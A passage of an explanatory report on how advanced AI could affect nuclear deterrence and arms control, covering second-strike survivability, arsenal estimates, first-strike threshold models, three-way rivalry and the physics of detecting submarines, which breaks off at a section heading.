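# Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control among States with Advanced AI

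## Nuclear deterrence, arms control and the question AI raises

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack or other hostile act by threatening a nuclear response. Nine states can make that threat. The two with by far the largest arsenals, the United States and Russia, have also relied on arms control, meaning negotiated limits on weapons and their deployment that make the threat less likely to end in war. Artificial intelligence could affect both deterrence and arms control. It might help a military find hidden missiles, break into an enemy's command network or shoot down incoming warheads. If it did these things well enough, a state could attack a nuclear-armed rival and escape retaliation. Even if it did them only fairly well, the rival might still fear such an attack and act on that fear.

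### Why the second strike matters more than the count

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the standard account of deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. A state deters an adversary by persuading it that an action would probably fail or do it more harm than good. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When both sides have it, striking first is suicidal, even for a side with ten times as many warheads.

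A little bookkeeping makes the point. The number of warheads that land in retaliation is roughly

$$R = N \times s \times c \times p$$

where $N$ is the size of the arsenal, $s$ the share that survives the attack, $c$ the share of survivors that receive a launch order, and $p$ the share that gets past missile defences. Newspapers report $N$. Usually $s$ matters more. Britain owns about 225 warheads and keeps only about 40 of them at sea at any given time, on a single submarine, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual count of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An attacker who destroyed everything else Britain has would still face those 40. A state with a thousand warheads at a few known airfields might have nothing left.

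Lalwani's three ways of defeating a second strike correspond to the three shares. A state could destroy the rival's weapons in a disarming first strike, also called a "splendid first strike". This is the extreme form of counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. The state could instead cut the links that carry the launch order, or build defences that could stop any weapons the rival still managed to fire. Any of these would have to push $R$ close to zero, and the attacker would have to be confident of that beforehand without being able to rehearse.

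Most academic theorists, Winter-Levy explained, think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves nothing useful, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. US policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This old disagreement matters a good deal because AI is far more likely to improve the odds of a partially successful strike than to guarantee a completely successful one.

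Even a secure second-strike capability does not stop rivals from spying, imposing sanctions or fighting through proxies. Drawing on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, Winter-Levy argues that it makes contests depend less on the balance of power and more on each side's resolve. The US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on the matters Moscow cares about most.

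### How the weapons survive

Silos are reinforced underground tubes at fixed locations that satellites can photograph. Their missiles rely on the silos' reinforcement and on their own numbers to survive an attack. The United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, so an attacker must use at least one accurate warhead to destroy each missile. Silo missiles are also the weapons that a government under attack feels most pressure to launch before they are destroyed.

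Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) are hard to find because seawater is nearly opaque to radar, sound travels through it unevenly, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. According to Kristensen and Korda, an American SSBN has room for 20 missiles, each normally carrying four or five warheads. Failing to find one submarine could therefore leave 80 to 100 warheads undetected.

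Mobile launchers are vehicles, mostly large trucks, that carry and fire a missile and survive by moving and hiding. Russia and China have them. Crews park them under netting or bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. The United States has none on its roads because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not accept nuclear weapons on the highway.

Bombers on the ground are the easiest nuclear delivery systems to destroy. They survive by scattering among airfields or by taking off on warning, and unlike missiles they can turn back. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers, leaving a fleet of about 60. Kristensen and Korda found from satellite images that Russia dispersed many of its bombers to three other bases that year.

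### Command, warning and stability

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, centres and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders. The American version included infrared satellites, ground radars, buried bunkers and airborne command posts. Lalwani put the number of separate American systems at more than 150; the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, puts it at more than 250. Duplication is the main protection for NC3. Some states have an additional protection. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country.

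Launch on warning means firing in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has landed. It keeps vulnerable missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but it relies entirely on the sensors being right. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A leader's decision time is the part of that flight between a credible warning and the last moment at which a response is possible. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads stand on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China appears to be moving toward a similar posture, though it continues to affirm that it would never use nuclear weapons first. The US Defense Department assesses that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

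Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear state gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by racing to build more weapons (arms-race stability). Arms control aims to secure both through ceilings on warheads and launchers, and through more modest measures such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. Verification means checking that a party keeps to a treaty, by inspection, data exchange or remote sensing. A government can also reduce danger on its own by conducting a fail-safe review, an internal examination of its nuclear systems for ways that accident, mistake or intrusion could lead to their use.

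### Nine arsenals, three of them large

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of some 70,300 in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' running tally, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The total still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they have already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025.

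| State | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

These are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for SIPRI. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The same small team produces the Federation's tally, so the close match between the two doesn't independently confirm either. The estimates have also become harder for outsiders to check since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range forces, expired along with its data exchanges.

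China's arsenal is growing fastest. The Pentagon put it in the low 200s in 2020 and now expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The projection of 1,500 by 2035 calls for more caution. The Pentagon published it in 2022 but left it out of its next three annual reports, though The Washington Times (2025) quoted a US general who was still using it. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, found that extending the 2019 to 2023 growth rate in a straight line gives exactly that number. They consider this growth feasible, but China's existing plutonium and enriched uranium would be enough for only about 1,000 warheads, and the Pentagon reported slower production through 2024. Earlier US projections were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it predicted more than 460 by 2020, over twice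 the Pentagon's count for that year.

A Chinese arsenal of 1,500 warheads would not mean parity either. The Washington Times compared that number with the roughly 1,700 warheads that Russia and the United States each deploy, but this sets all of China's weapons against only a fraction of theirs. 1,500 is well under half of the whole American stockpile. The 1,000 expected by 2030 would be about a quarter of either large stockpile, as SIPRI pointed out in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, doubts that China is trying to reach parity quickly. Zhang reads Chinese sources as showing that leaders since the 1960s have sized the force to whichever country they considered the main adversary. If that is right, American progress in counterforce, with or without AI, gives China a reason to build more.

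Three large arsenals are harder to balance than two. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers and both feel safe. Suppose that each of three rivals, with arsenals $a$, $b$ and $c$, insists on matching the other two combined, in case they act together. Then $a \geq b + c$ and $b \geq a + c$. Adding these gives $c \leq 0$, so these two demands are compatible only if the third state disarms. With today's stockpiles, the United States would need 5,020 warheads to match Russia and China together, and Russia would then need 5,640 to match the United States and China. *U.S. Enters Unprecedented Three-Way Nuclear Rivalry With China and Russia* (Chin and Mandhana, 2026) reports that some arms-control experts call this a "three-body problem", after the physics puzzle.

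The combined size of two rivals' arsenals matters only to states that insist on matching it. A government content with a secure second strike can ignore the total, since a few hundred surviving warheads deter two enemies about as well as one. But governments that plan for counterforce, or strikes on enemy nuclear forces, do count, because every new silo is another target. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says American worry about China's buildup was one of the obstacles to extending New START, and doubts that the two-power model of arms control can be adapted to three. China has refused to negotiate limits while it has far fewer weapons than the United States.

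### The premise: powerful AI and no decisive lead

Suppose several states have powerful AI and none has a decisive lead. The AI is then non-decisive, meaning it gives a state large advantages but does not let that state disarm or dominate its nuclear-armed rivals.

For the United States and China, this fits the evidence reasonably well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The gap looks smaller when measured by test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford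 University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October.

Months are the more useful unit here because what matters is how long one state would hold a capability before its rival could copy or counter it. Seven months is a long time in the AI industry, but it is very short compared with the years it takes to build a missile-defence system. These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, however, and a military's lead in using AI could be larger or smaller.

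A fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve themselves from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, would invalidate the premise. According to Winter-Levy, the danger depends on how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage and how quickly threatened states adapt. If they adapt too slowly, their second strike may be vulnerable for a time. They would notice some advances, since nobody can fill an ocean with sensors in secret, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how a rival analyses intelligence it already collects. American and British aircraft discovered the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by catching radioactive dust on paper filters. The Modern War Institute points out that there is no equivalent way to detect superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field.

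### Obsolete, more dangerous, or much the same

There are three competing claims about what AI will do to nuclear deterrence. The boldest is that AI will make it obsolete. Winter-Levy names the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks among those who have written about AI giving one state complete dominance. The Modern War Institute lays out the case for obsolescence before rejecting it. A superintelligent system might locate submarines from minute temperature disturbances in the water, or disable an enemy's command network. Alternatively, a state might grow so rich, or so skilled at manipulation, that its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer gave them any leverage. Winter-Levy responds to this second argument by pointing out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy a thousand times the size of North Korea's and still cannot coerce it on the issues it cares about. If one state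 did gain complete dominance, this report's premise of deterrence among states with advanced AI would no longer hold.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), written after a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, the Federation of American Scientists argues that AI will make deterrence more dangerous. This claim does not depend on such a breakthrough. AI may erode some countries' capacity for assured retaliation, and a government that expects to lose its weapons has a motive to use them first. AI may also leave diplomats and officials less time to calm a crisis. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it, would make that time less useful. The usual proposed remedy is human control, the commitment that people, not software, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. What that requires in practice is disputed. The Stanford scholar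 Herbert Lin has observed that official pledges often do not make clear whether they cover judging early-warning data.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy make the clearest case that AI will leave deterrence largely unchanged. They argue partly from physics and partly from how cheap it is to hide weapons. Netting, decoys and faster trucks make a disarming strike harder, and a defender can use them without frontier AI. The attacker must find every submarine, launcher and silo at the same time. Even if an AI reported that it had located all of China's weapons, a president might not believe it or be willing to risk the country on it.

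This is a weaker rebuttal to the Federation than it appears, because Winter-Levy grants that the same countermeasures amount to an arms race, that trucks driven faster have more accidents, and that a government afraid for its command network may hand launch authority to junior officers. Nuclear war could therefore become more likely even if second-strike forces survived everywhere. The two camps disagree mostly about how leaders will behave while they are unsure whether their forces are safe, which engineering analysis cannot settle.

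### What follows for work on nuclear risk

Treaties and hotlines could still help prevent catastrophe even if AI is about to make deterrence obsolete, so that prospect alone doesn't show that people working on nuclear risk should switch to AI. The change would take time, and a state that saw its deterrent slipping away would have the strongest reason to threaten war before it was gone. Work on nuclear risk becomes more valuable if AI makes deterrence more dangerous, and keeps its current value if little changes. That value is already significant because more than 2,000 warheads are on high alert.

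The answer also affects the AI race. A country with a secure second strike can lose the race and remain safe from conquest, but for a country without one, losing might be fatal, so racing or sabotage begins to look prudent. Lalwani therefore favours measures that make sense either way, including reviews of nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, and restraint in how officials talk about AI wonder weapons. Perry World House also sees an opening for diplomacy, because worry about AI has already produced modest cooperation on nuclear risk outside the traditional treaties, and militaries absorb new technology slowly enough for agreements reached now to matter for years.

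Nobody has observed a nuclear crisis between states with advanced AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Deterrence theory predicts what rivals would do from assumptions about what they want and know, but it cannot establish that those assumptions hold. Engineering studies and cost estimates can set limits on what sensors and interceptors achieve, though the best data are secret. The historical record of false alarms and treaties involves real stakes but older machines, while experiments with people and crises simulated by language models involve the new machines without real stakes. Observed systems show what governments have built, and official promises show what they will admit to. Verification trials test whether particular tools work, and forecasts collect expert judgement on what cannot yet be measured.

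## What deterrence theory predicts when rivals have unequal AI

Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that a nuclear state with much better AI than its rival still cannot dictate terms unless the AI takes away the rival's second-strike capability. They extended the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Deterrence theory gives great weight to resolve between nuclear powers because the side that cares more about a dispute will tolerate a greater risk of nuclear war. A state can press a nuclear-armed rival over trade or influence abroad, but if it threatens the rival's territory or the survival of its government, it risks nuclear retaliation. By this reasoning, an AI lead would make a state richer and strengthen its conventional forces, but it would not remove this limit on coercion.

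Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in 2025 challenges this view. As *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* in Foreign Affairs pointed out, Moscow's doctrine held that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked them anyway. The theory can explain this, since Ukraine was fighting for its survival and had good reason to run the greater risk. But nobody can measure resolve beforehand, so a theory that depends on it predicts little about any particular crisis.

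The opposing doctrine is that an AI lead would be decisive despite nuclear deterrence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as expecting that a lead of mere months might be enough to overcome nuclear deterrents. One mechanism the paper lists is cyberwarfare that completely disables retaliation. On that mechanism, at least, the two camps agree that domination depends on eliminating a rival's ability to retaliate, but they disagree about whether any state could do so.

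Lalwani and Winter-Levy see obstacles to each of the three routes (destroying the weapons, disabling command, blocking the missiles) beyond the difficulty of finding everything at once. Some command bunkers lie under 700 metres of rock and would survive a direct nuclear hit. Decoys cost less than interceptors, and a state facing a perfect missile shield could still send a bomb by underwater drone or smuggle one in.

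The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole plan. Testing malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war, and a mock-up is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a system the rival keeps secret. The attacker must also be sure it has seen through every deception, and Lalwani cites the RAND scholar Edward Geist's point that defenders can use AI to deceive better.

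### How sure an attacker has to be

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reduces the attacker's choice to one line. The paper is mainly about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks, and it uses the nuclear standoff as a contrast. A first strike pays when the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-p)D}{p}$$

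Here $p$ is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, whereas in the earlier retaliation formula it was the share of warheads that gets past defences. $D$ is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails and the rival retaliates. $I$ is the loss the attacker bears whether or not the strike works. The formula comes from setting the expected value of striking, $pV - (1-p)D - I$, equal to the value of waiting. Tan assumes the value of waiting is zero because a credible second strike keeps the peace.

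Let $I$ be 10 and $D$ be 1,000, in whatever units a government uses to weigh catastrophe. At $p = 0.5$ the prize must be worth about 1,020, which is more than $D$. At $p = 0.9$ it need only be worth about 122, and at $p = 0.99$ about 20. More destructive retaliation helps less as $p$ rises, so a state with a vulnerable arsenal cannot make up for it with more powerful weapons. Multiplying $D$ by ten raises the threshold by 9,000 at $p = 0.5$, but by only about 91 at $p = 0.99$.

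*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), which models how an alliance's decision rules affect its threats, gives a simpler version of Tan's inequality, with $I$ set to zero. An attack is worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below $B/(B+C)$, where $B$ is the benefit of attacking and $C$ is the harm from retaliation. If the benefit is a tenth of the harm, an attack is worthwhile when the chance of retaliation is below about 9 percent.

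The term $I$ may matter a great deal. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none, so $D$ contained no nuclear retaliation. The United States still didn't attack. Winter-Levy's explanation is that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack, and that they did not want another war or to be called the aggressor. One case from a time when there were few bombs is weak evidence, but it suggests that $I$ includes political and moral costs as well as hardware.

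*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that those costs could shrink. Missiles accurate to within metres could destroy silos with very small warheads and little fallout, killing perhaps tens of thousands of people where older plans would have killed millions. If leaders came to see such a strike as an ordinary act of war, $I$ would fall and the "nuclear taboo" would restrain them less, but the risk of retaliation, $(1-p)D$, would not change.

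Tan's main result is that the AGI race lacks this brake. If a badly designed AGI ruins everyone, the laggard suffers as much as the leader, so $D$ appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The threshold for deploying becomes $I/((1-2S)p)$, where $p$ is now the chance that the AGI is safe and $S$ is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. With $S = 0$ and $p = 0.5$, the threshold is 20, however large the catastrophe. Tan sets $S$ near zero by assuming that the winner dominates the loser completely, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy deny. A nuclear deterrent that survives the race would in effect raise $S$. At $S = 0.4$ the threshold is already 100, and it rises without limit as $S$ approaches one half. A secure second-strike capability may therefore restrain the AI race as well as the nuclear one.

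### A hundred and ten targets

If a rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and a strike has the same independent chance $r$ of destroying each, then the chance $p$ of destroying them all is $r^{110}$.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 110 | Average number of survivors | Prize needed, with $I$ = 10 and $D$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4% | 5.5 | about 284,000 |
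| 0.99 | 33% | 1.1 | about 2,050 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.11 | about 128 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 0.01 | about 21 |

A military that could destroy any given submarine or launcher 95% of the time would still have almost no chance of destroying them all, as a disarming strike requires. Even at 99%, the gain from a successful strike would have to be twice the loss from a failed one to justify the attempt. The danger rises sharply only at very high reliability, somewhere between 99% and 99.99%. How close real sensors come to those figures is an engineering question.

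The table treats the outcomes for the 110 targets as independent, which they would not be in a real attack. An attacker would probably rely on the same AI system, fed by the same satellites and sonar, to find every target. If the system can locate one submarine, it can probably locate the others, and a decoy or corrupted data feed that defeats it once may defeat it everywhere. This correlation raises the chance that the attacker destroys every target. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated and $r$ were 0.95, the attacker would destroy everything 95 percent of the time and nothing the other 5 percent.

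Dependence between strikes can also hurt the attacker. The first explosion alerts the remaining crews, who may scatter or fire, and a drone trailing one submarine can't trail another. Each success then makes the next less likely, and the chance of destroying every target can drop to zero. Even an accurate estimate of 95 percent per target is therefore compatible with any overall chance between 0 and 95 percent.

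This is why the lack of testing matters so much. Suppose simulations put $p$ at 0.99, but the president sees one chance in ten that the simulations are worthless and the strike would fail. The president's $p$ is then about 0.89, and the threshold rises from 20 to 134. An attack that depends on one AI system replaces many small doubts with one large doubt that more computing cannot remove.

Two considerations favour the attacker. The first is that the three routes help each other, which people can miss if they judge each route hopeless by itself. Suppose $r$ is 0.95, each launcher carries one warhead, and interceptors stop 90 percent of the warheads the survivors fire, which is a generous assumption. The interceptors raise the chance that no launcher's warhead gets through from 0.6 percent to about 61 percent. The submarines hold the attacker's overall chance of escaping unharmed down to about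 36 percent, because some of the 80 to 100 warheads on any boat that got away would almost certainly land.

The other is the old dispute over damage limitation. The formula treats any surviving weapon as total failure, in line with the academic view. Suppose a government counts a surviving launcher as 50 units of damage and a surviving submarine as 1,000, and expects to collect the prize anyway. If each target has a 0.99 chance of being destroyed, an average of one launcher and a tenth of a submarine survive, so the expected damage is 150 and the threshold is 160 instead of 2,050. Lalwani and Winter-Levy's conclusion is much better supported if leaders take the academic view than if they follow US policy.

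### Fear without a breakthrough

The theory so far assumes that waiting is safe, but a government that expects to lose its deterrent will doubt that. Pimpale argues that great powers would react as soon as they believed AI might make their forces vulnerable, years before anyone had built the necessary satellites and interceptors, which Pimpale expects AI to make far cheaper. They would enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times, rely more on launch on warning, and target each other's satellites and chip supplies. Pimpale's opponents Winter-Levy and Lalwani also warn of similar reactions from states that overestimate a rival's AI. They worry most about states with fewer resources and less practice, such as India and Pakistan.

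A small change to Tan's model shows why belief is enough. Let $q$ be the chance, in a government's own estimate, that its rival is about to strike, and let the damage from being struck also be $D$. Then attacking first pays, even with nothing to win, whenever

$$q > (1-p) + \frac{I}{D}$$

With the same numbers as before, a government that thinks its strike has an even chance of disarming the rival ($p = 0.5$) must be 51 percent sure that an attack is coming before it has reason to strike first. At $p = 0.9$, the threshold falls to 11 percent, and at $p = 0.99$, to 2 percent. The state with the better AI has the higher $p$, so it is the one more likely to strike first out of fear. Its weaker rival has little hope of disarming it and so no reason to strike first, but has strong reason to put its own missiles on hair-trigger alert. That raises $q$, the leader's estimate of the chance that an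 attack is coming.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into war in this way, each fearing the other's fear, and called the compounding a "multiplier" effect. In a simpler model than full rational choice, each side's chance of attacking, $q$, is a base rate $a$ plus a fraction $k$ of the other side's chance, so $q = a/(1-k)$. A base rate of 1 percent becomes 2 percent when $k$ is 0.5 and 10 percent when $k$ is 0.9, just short of the 11 percent at which the state with $p = 0.9$ should attack.

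The weaker state also has a motive for preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be worse off later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the fear that the winner of the AI race would use its advantage to end other countries' independence, and suggests that some governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent that outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the motive is especially strong when the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate. Such a promise is hard to believe because the leader would have to keep it after it no longer needed to.

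Still, preventive nuclear war makes little sense for a state whose own strike would fail. Winter-Levy also notes that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, but don't know what would follow from losing an AI race, which might be tolerable. A rival's AI projects are a more plausible target. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will stop each other's most ambitious AI projects by hacking or even bombing data centres. Such attacks might not stay limited, since the victim would also be a nuclear power.

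How long the fear lasts depends on how fast a threatened state can adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the discouraging example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, on which work began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Nets and decoys for trucks take much less time. The United States, the leading AI power, has the deterrent that is slowest to modify because it keeps a much larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does.

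More launchers would also help a defender survive a first strike. If an attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher, going from 100 launchers to 200 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 37 percent to 13 percent. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observed that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for disarmament, using limits on missile numbers as his example. If 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, an attacker needs about 200 missiles against a force of 200 but about 800 against a force of 400. A larger arsenal can therefore make a crisis safer, though it also gives rivals a reason to build more weapons and increases the number that could be involved in an accident.

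### Why uncertainty might make states careful

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, questions the pessimistic assumption that governments respond to uncertainty by taking chances. He points out that militaries want their weapons to work and leaders dislike limiting their own options. No large dataset of real nuclear attacks exists, so an AI warning system would have to learn from simulated ones. That is a reason to fear such a system, but also a reason for generals not to buy it. A good system might help by detecting a launch sooner and giving leaders more time to think.

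Horowitz reconciles the two views by arguing that they apply at different times. The most dangerous period comes first, when people overrate a new technology and trust it when they shouldn't. Then, often after accidents, they trust it less than it deserves. In the nuclear setting, this "trust gap" could result in a false alarm that a better system would have exposed. Expectations match performance only after people gain experience with the technology. This sequence is only a tendency, since some technologies skip the early hype. The worst case is a system that is good enough to excite its buyers but still unreliable. An excellent system makes fewer mistakes, and a poor one may never enter service, so faster progress does not simply mean more danger.

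Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to automate its nuclear forces depends mostly on how confident it is in its second strike. A confident state can keep its old analogue procedures, while one that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of an attack may accept an unreliable machine because it is fast. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does, and explains Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear torpedoes and bombers the same way. Autocrats may also want automation because it removes people who might refuse orders.

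Horowitz's argument offers limited reassurance, because the caution it describes applies to states that feel their deterrents are secure, and an unequal AI race makes some states doubt theirs. If Horowitz is right, a widening American lead would change American nuclear practice little but push the weaker side, whose systems outsiders can see and influence least, toward the most reckless automation. The argument also covers only AI built for particular tasks, not AGI, so it offers little guidance on a sudden leap in general ability.

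### Three or more rivals

Adding a third nuclear power changes an attacker's calculations in several ways, some of which favour peace. A state that wants to escape all retaliation must disarm two rivals at once. If each rival has 110 targets and the strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each target, the chance of destroying them all falls from 33 percent with one rival to 11 percent with two.

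A state that attacks one rival leaves itself more exposed to a third. Krepinevich (2022), in the Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, adds a third scorpion to Robert Oppenheimer's image of the two superpowers as scorpions in a bottle. Whichever stings first has used some of its venom and still faces an enemy that has used none. In Tan's formula this exposure belongs with $I$, because the attacker faces it even if the strike works. If it adds 100, the threshold at $p = 0.5$ rises by a fifth, from 1,020 to 1,220, but at $p = 0.99$ it rises sixfold, from 20 to 121. A third party therefore raises the threshold most, in proportional terms, when the victim's own deterrent has nearly gone.

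Krepinevich doubts that the presence of a third nuclear power would be enough to deter a first strike. A government that believes an attack is coming compares striking first with being struck first, and being struck first would leave it facing a second enemy while weakened. This strengthens what Schelling called "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". The third power also has to be hostile to the attacker. An American president planning to attack China would have to think hard about Russia, whereas a Chinese leader planning to attack the United States might worry about Russia less.

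Analysts also disagree about how many weapons must survive. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the requirement at 400, enough to destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Krepinevich argues that facing two great rivals doubles the requirement to 800, because firing 400 weapons at China would leave none to deter Russia. But the same 400 weapons deter both rivals until they are fired, so a government needs 800 only if it expects its rivals to attack together or in turn, or wants to keep deterring attacks after a nuclear war has begun.

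AI would make it harder to keep these rivalries separate. Radar satellites that the United States built to track Chinese launchers could also track Russian ones, so Moscow would have to respond, and Beijing might then respond to Moscow. Krepinevich fears that a low treaty ceiling could even draw in India and Pakistan by making great-power status seem within reach, and suggests a limit of about 6,000 deployed weapons for each of the three large powers to discourage others from trying to join them. Like Schelling's arithmetic, this reasoning covers only the incentive to strike and leaves out the added risk of theft and error that comes with thousands more warheads.

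*Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (Atlantic Council, 2022) found some action and reaction among Washington, Moscow and Beijing but strikingly little arms racing, and attributed many of their nuclear decisions to other causes. In *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle*, Luchina (2025) sees an accelerating three-way race that will be very hard to stop. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because much happened between them, including several years of rapid Chinese growth, but neither isolates the effect of AI.

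### The missing values

Theory can't determine $p$, which depends on how far sonar carries, how quickly crews move and whether decoys work. Small differences matter a great deal. The table shows that going from 99 to 99.9 percent per target cuts the prize needed for a strike by a factor of 16. Theory also can't determine what leaders believe about $p$, and they act on those beliefs. If the leading state privately puts $p$ at 0.1 while its rival is convinced that it is 0.9, the rival puts its missiles on alert even though the leading state isn't considering an attack. Horowitz concedes that the evidence to choose between the optimists and the pessimists doesn't yet exist. Measurements of sensors can at least narrow the range for $p$, although leaders will be reading classified estimates that may be better or worse than the public ones.

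## Technical studies of finding submarines and mobile missiles

To disarm a rival that hides its weapons, an attacker has to detect each submarine and launcher, track it, and then destroy all of them at nearly the same moment. Detecting a target means picking it out of its surroundings once. To track it, the attacker must keep a current estimate of its position, possibly for weeks, because the attacker cannot know when it will want to strike in a crisis. Headlines about "transparent oceans" are usually only about detection. Engineers have published many studies of both detection and tracking, and the results put rough limits on $p$, the chance that a strike disarms the rival.

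### Why the sea leaves mainly sound

Salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives small currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat, and the wave loses nearly two thirds of its strength over every

$$\delta \approx \frac{250}{\sqrt{f}} \text{ metres}$$

where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. For a radar working at one gigahertz, $\delta$ is about 8 millimetres. At 10 kilohertz it is 2.5 metres, which is enough for a navy to send orders to a submarine near the surface, but waves that long cannot show where a submarine is. Blue-green light reaches some tens of metres in clear water. Sound can travel hundreds of kilometres.

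*Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes active from passive sonar. Active sonar sends out pulses of sound and measures the echoes. It can find a nearly silent submarine, but the submarine can hear the pulses from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echoes, so it usually detects the searcher first. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the searcher. However, it gives the submarine's direction without a reliable distance, and the searcher has to manoeuvre to work that out.

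Passive sonar detects slow submarines at much shorter range than fast ones, and missile submarines on patrol move slowly. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites Chinese estimates for American equipment in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between the East China Sea and the Pacific. An array towed behind a ship would detect a fast submarine at 3 to 49 kilometres and a slow one at 1 to 6. A large array on the seabed would detect a slow one at 5 to 63 kilometres.

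A sonar system must also distinguish submarines from noise. Its computer makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour, nearly all of them about empty water. If it makes a million and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000 times, it raises ten false alarms an hour, while a real submarine might pass once a month. A higher detection threshold reduces false alarms but also misses faint submarines. Tracking software joins detections into paths, and it can join false alarms into paths too. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

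### Magnetism, lasers, wakes and drones

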